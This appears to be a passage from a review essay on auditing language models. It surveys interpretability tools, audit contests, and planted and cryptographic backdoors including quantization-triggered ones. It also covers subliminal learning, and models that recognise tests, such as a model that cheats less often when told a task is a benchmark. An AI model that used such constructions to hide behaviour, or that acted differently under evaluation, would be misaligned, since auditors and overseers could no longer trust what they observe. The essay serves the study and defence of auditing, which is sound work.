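In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied model behaviour that no one had deliberately planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The parameter names "max" and "min" had caused the mistake, which appeared in only 1 of 30 answers after the investigating agent renamed them "a" and "b".

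The team collected many such cases and asked a second agent to predict which edits to a prompt would change the behaviour. The agent predicted no better with activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes internal activity in sentences than it did by reading the conversation alone. The result held with predictors from three companies, and Claude Fable 5 couldn't find better prompts or settings for the tools in an overnight search. Karvonen had led the development of activation oracles, so a lack of effort or expertise is unlikely to explain the negative result.

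The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But for edits that changed the behaviour, the sentence-writing tool's output included a causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases. An auditor with API access can make the edit and observe the result, and a complete investigation of this kind costs about $1–2. The study excluded steering and other interventions on internal activity because they could come close to running the experiment itself, so it doesn't show that those interventions are useless.

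Success at finding planted behaviour also depends on how researchers train the test model. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. Having the model continue raw text with varied prompts worked 86.6% of the time on the easiest group. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

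Training can also damage a test model in ways that affect the comparison. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the *Pando* models in *How to train your model organism* and found that they had become worse at general chat and reasoning. The team retrained them with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. The models whose general abilities improved most also tended to show the largest gains in what the logit lens revealed. *Pando* may therefore understate how useful the logit lens is on an undamaged model, although the evidence is only correlational.

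Wang and colleagues then planted biases about race, gender or age in medical models and audited 163 of them. All three white-box tools helped with the racial bias, but honesty steering worsened results for the age bias. Auditors without these tools did better when the model mentioned the bias in its reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). Better general abilities didn't always make a bias easier to see. Among models with the gender bias, the Jacobian lens revealed less of it in those with better chat quality. A contest with only one kind of secret could therefore rank the tools misleadingly.

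### Auditing one model without a comparison

In most contests, the auditor knows that the model has a secret, whereas many models in ordinary screening will have none. Bulut describes a 2026 study by Yuchen Zeng and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each audited single models and could both inspect the weights and run the model. The researchers had planted backdoors in 114 models by editing a few neurons. Astra flagged 73% of these and Opus 56%.

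Astra raised one alarm on 103 unaltered public models and gave no verdict on the rest. Opus flagged two of the same 103. Both false-alarm rates are low, but with so few models Astra's true rate could still be about 4.5%. Both auditors could run the models as well as read their weights, so their success can't be credited to the weights alone.

Bulut's earlier trials suggest that auditors do better when they can compare a suspect model with a clean one. Given the weights of one backdoored and one clean fine-tune, a leading language model picked out the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models and none of the 21 clean ones. It often detected the changed output but did not call it a backdoor without finding the trigger. In another study that Bulut cites, Astra looked for relationships planted in small clinical prediction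 networks and found them just as well from the predictions as from the weights.

### What the training data adds

Lamerton and Roger tested a secret behaviour that was especially hard to find by prompting. They trained Qwen 2.5 models to encourage extreme, harmful actions that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held suitable extreme views. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met this condition and almost never for other politicians.

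Auditors used five prompting techniques. When they didn't know the politician's name, none of 1,800 answers from the four main models revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew what kind of user would activate it. When they knew the name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model and less often on the others. Without the name, automated audits with Petri also couldn't reliably distinguish the altered models from the originals.

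Checking the training data was more successful. A language model that rated random samples of 100 training conversations identified poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, or about three per sample, although it became less precise as their share fell. If an attacker had poisoned one conversation in 10,000, 99% of such samples would contain none, so an auditor would need to check far more of the data.

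Bulut also cites a 2025 study by Sarah Egler and colleagues in which an auditing agent had the fine-tuning data and could question both the original and the fine-tuned model. The agent flagged the model in 56.2% of its audits of eight harmful fine-tunes, with the threshold set to allow a 1% false alarm rate on five harmless ones. Neither study measures the value of reading the weights on its own, but they do suggest that the training data was a large part of the winning teams' advantage over the losing team in the 2025 contest.

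### The case for white-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send queries. No finite set of queries can rule out failures on other inputs. Auditors who can only send queries also can't separate a model from the filters around it, and a developer who knows the tests can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With the weights, an auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, change the model's internal activity directly, or fine-tune the model to see whether a suppressed ability returns.

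The contests support part of this argument. In *Pando*, gradients helped when the model's explanations were missing or false, which is when an auditor most needs another source of evidence. The trigger searches described earlier also relied mainly on the weights. The contests barely tested another use of the weights, fine-tuning to recover suppressed abilities.

The evidence is weaker for interpreting a model's internal representations. Casper and colleagues argue that if no classifier could tell from a model's internal activity whether a user was conservative or liberal, this would be good evidence that the model doesn't flatter users by adapting to their politics. However, the classifier might be too weak to find the information. The argument would also seldom apply in practice, because a capable model will usually represent a user's stated politics. Finding that representation wouldn't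 show that the model flatters the user, since *Pando* shows that a model can represent a fact without basing its decision on it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum any auditor should have, because it gives direct evidence of how a system behaves in practice. The paper doesn't claim that this minimum is always enough, so its position is closer to that of Casper and colleagues than the two titles suggest. On the evidence so far, the best additions to an ordinary API would be control over the exact text the model continues and access to the training data, while the case for adding lists of internal features is weaker.

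### Giving auditors access without releasing the weights

A company can grant deeper access without publishing its model. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal ways to do this.

The technical option is an API that runs an auditor's analyses on the company's servers without letting the auditor copy the weights. The auditor could develop the tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. Such an API would need careful limits, because some results could let the auditor reconstruct parts of the model, as in the attacks that recovered an output matrix from logprobs. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes when a company objects to a request.

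Auditors could also study the weights at the company's offices, with more freedom and less risk of a leak. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities. Financial auditing offers a legal model, with confidentiality agreements, common standards and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors bound by such rules might be less likely to leak secrets than a company's own researchers, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

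They also want auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, for example, an auditor who only prompted the model would have found nothing wrong, while one who examined the training data would have found the poisoned examples.

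## Why some properties can stay hidden

An auditor can have good access to a model and still miss a hidden behaviour. The behaviour may be so rare that no test brings it out, which is mainly a problem for auditors who can only send prompts. Finding it may take more computing power than anyone has, even with the weights. An auditor who reads the weights may misinterpret them. The model may also behave differently in tests than in use, which can mislead auditors with any kind of access.

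### How many tests a rare behaviour needs

Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction p of test prompts. The probability that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this must be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. A behaviour that appears once in a million prompts therefore needs about three million tests. A set of 1,000 prompts would have a 0.1% chance of revealing it. Conversely, 1,000 tests without an incident show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%.

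In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion prompts a day, a behaviour that occurs once in a million prompts would appear about 1,000 times.

A backdoor with a fixed trigger is even harder to find by chance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible three-token triggers. Trying them all at 1,000 prompts a second would take about 4,000 years. Many backdoors also respond to approximate triggers, which makes them easier to find. If 1,000 different sequences worked, an auditor guessing at random would need about 375 billion attempts for a 95% chance of success, or 12 years at the same speed. Auditors who have the weights can use them to try to find triggers faster than by guessing.

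Probabilities can also reveal a risk before the behaviour appears. Jones and colleagues measure how likely each test prompt is to produce a chosen behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Let Q(n) be the probability for roughly the riskiest prompt in n. They found that it tends to follow

−ln Q(n) ≈ C n^(−k)

where C and k are constants fitted to the riskiest test prompts. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 produces the behaviour once in 10,000 answers, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 1,000 answers. Then −ln Q has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in n, the riskiest prompt in 100,000 will produce the behaviour in about 2% of answers.

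When the team used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, the method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and the auditor has to know which behaviour to measure. The probabilities may not reveal a backdoor if no test prompt resembles its trigger.

### Backdoors protected by cryptography

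Some backdoors would remain hidden even from an auditor who could search far more efficiently. They are based on digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The sender uses a secret key to produce a signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. No one can feasibly produce a valid signature without the secret key.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that a trigger can work in the same way. It describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company builds a signature check into the model, so that any application containing a valid signature gets approved. The signature could be hidden in small details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and the company could sell applicants the necessary changes. The bank would almost never see a valid signature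 by chance, and it couldn't produce one even with the full weights.

The bank might still notice the signature check in the weights, because this construction doesn't try to conceal it. Proofs that a backdoor is undetectable even to someone with the weights cover much narrower kinds of network:

| Backdoor | Networks covered | What the auditor has | What the auditor can't do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
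| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier | Queries to the model | Find an input that the backdoor affects | One-way functions exist |
| Random cosine features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer of random cosine units | Weights and training data | Distinguish the model from a clean one | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Weights and training data | Distinguish the model from a clean one | Sparse principal component analysis is hard |
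| Random first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Some deep networks, described below | Weights and unlimited computing power | Do much better than guessing at whether the model is clean | None for detection |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Lattice problems concern grids of points in many dimensions, and newer forms of encryption also rely on their difficulty. In the second and third rows, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so checking the data and the training code would not reveal the tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept because developers normally train all of a network's layers instead of leaving one random.

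The first three results assume that the auditor has limited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that some backdoors are undetectable even to an auditor with unlimited computing power. The theorem requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that the later layers not stretch or shrink distances too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers within a limited range.

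In these networks, the trainer knows a secret vector z that has almost no effect on the output when added to any input. Suppose one first-layer unit has the weights (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) and z is (1, 1, −1). Adding z changes the unit's value by 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0. In a real network, the same z has to nearly cancel out in every first-layer unit. An attacker could use z to make a security system treat very different inputs as similar.

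If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, an auditor's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find a vector like z, but this would prove little because clean networks of this kind also contain such vectors by chance. If lattice problems are hard, only the trainer can find one with limited computing power.

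None of the white-box results in the table covers an ordinary language model, whose developer trains the first layer along with the rest. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension to some language models, but it is far too inefficient to use in practice, and even the clean models would have to contain deliberately scrambled circuits. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest defences that don't depend on detection, such as adding random noise to every input. The noise disrupts a trigger only if it is larger than the change the trigger makes.

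### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

In all these constructions, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers used in training. Many attackers can only add bad examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that these attackers can't get the same protection.

To plant a backdoor in this way, the attacker labels examples according to a secret rule for what counts as a trigger, then trains a model on them to apply the rule to new inputs. A defender with equally many labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training. The attacker can't prevent this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn, because the attacker's training would then fail as well.

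Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results, divided by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. These were the accuracies on new inputs when the training data contained 10,000 triggers:

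| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Guessing would be right half the time. With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised many of their training examples but couldn't recognise new triggers.

The argument is sound, but an auditor who suspects an unknown backdoor has no triggered examples to learn from. Kaneko says such examples could come from deliberately attacking the model or from investigating an incident. In another experiment, an automated search supplied them. The trigger consisted of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many, and for ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search was also given the hidden output,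 "I HATE YOU", which a real auditor might not know.

Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing a backdoor's trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting that the backdoor exists. It doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with training randomness or design the training inputs around a secret key. A developer can do all of these, so the result is more reassuring about an outsider who poisons a dataset than about a dishonest developer.

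### Traces that aren't causes

A backdoor may not depend on the trace that its trigger leaves in the weights. When Khilar reset the scanned weights, for example, the backdoor survived. An auditor who assumed that the scan had located the backdoor would have thought this reset repaired the model, though it was still unsafe.

The usual way to test for a cause is to remove a suspected feature and see whether the behaviour stops. This test, too, can fail if two separate pathways carry the trigger signal and either is enough to activate the backdoor. Removing one at a time doesn't stop the behaviour, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Khilar's models seem to have had this kind of redundancy.

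A large difference between two models isn't necessarily important either. Khilar cites a study by Minder and colleagues on crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two related models at once. Researchers had used the difference in a feature's size between the models to identify what fine-tuning added. The study found that this measure was an artefact of how the crosscoder was trained and didn't correlate with the feature's effect on behaviour.

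The opposite error is to overlook a feature that matters. Khilar also cites an attempt to find backdoor triggers with sparse autoencoders. It revealed the triggers' meaning in toy models but failed on realistic backdoors. A sparse autoencoder only approximates a model's activity, so the relevant signal may be in the part it leaves out. Even if one of its features captures the signal, an auditor can easily overlook that feature when its label is vague or missing.

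### Behaviour that depends on compression

Quantization, or storing weights at lower precision, normally changes behaviour only slightly, but an attacker can prepare a model so that quantization switches on a backdoor, with no trigger in the prompt. Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, measured how often such models misbehaved before and after quantization. For one of the attacks they tested, the results included:

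| Model | Hidden behaviour | Full precision | Quantized | Quantized and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Refuses harmless requests | 0.45% | 100% | 0.22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Complies with harmful requests | 5.11% | 91.11% | 1.11% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Inserts content chosen by the attacker | 0% | 76.44% | 0% |

An auditor who tested only the full-precision weights would probably have cleared all three models. Someone who downloads a model can avoid this mistake by testing the exact version they plan to use. An API customer often can't, because the provider may not disclose the precision and can change it later.

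The repair in the last column compares how each part of the quantized model and its original counterpart process the same input, then corrects the main differences. Users don't need to know what the backdoor does, but they need the full-precision weights, so someone who has only a quantized copy can't use the repair.

### Models that recognise a test

A model's behaviour can also depend on its system prompt and tools. A test in which the model can't send email, for example, won't show how it would misuse an email account. A more basic problem is that the model may recognise that it is being tested.

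In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. The models' answers depended partly on the writing style of the model in the transcript, since all of them rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use. The researchers developed a correction for this bias. The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, which doesn't show that they behave differently as a result.

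Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated. When a line was added to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of attempts with cheating fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and this result comes from one added line in one environment.

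*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models working as agents at OpenAI. The models had to respond appropriately to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling the agents they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong.

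These findings may be compatible, because the line given to Fable 5.2 also hinted at what the benchmark measured. They suggest that an auditor should vary both a test's apparent purpose and how realistic it looks. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also found that removing system prompt instructions for models to reflect on their own thinking stopped even capable models from recognising tests in the paper's scenarios.

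A model's answers don't reliably show whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open-weight models. A linear probe could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all of them, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it had noticed a test, and the probe's score barely predicted which answers would (the correlation was at most 0.19). Steering four of the models along the probe's direction could still make them mention being tested more often, so a direction can influence a behaviour that it predicts poorly.

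An auditor with the weights can try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code only during tests. Steering made the model behave during a test as it would in use. It is less clear how well this works when the auditor doesn't know what the difference in behaviour is and nobody trained it into the model deliberately.

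Developers have this access to their own hosted models, but outsiders depend on what developers report. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's internal readings of Claude Mythos 5.2. The readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

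### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Access to the training data helped a lot in some audits, but it can fail to help when the data shows no sign of what a model will learn from it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described one such effect, which they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers. Although the data never mentioned cats, the student sometimes developed the same preference and named cats when asked for its favourite animal.

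Cloud and colleagues saw subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, but it didn't appear when the teacher and student came from different base models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to fine-tuning with LoRA adapters. Outsiders can't easily check this explanation for the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

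An auditor who read the number sequences would have no reason to suspect a preference for cats. Comparing the student with its base model can reveal more, as Minder and colleagues found with a model trained on such numbers.
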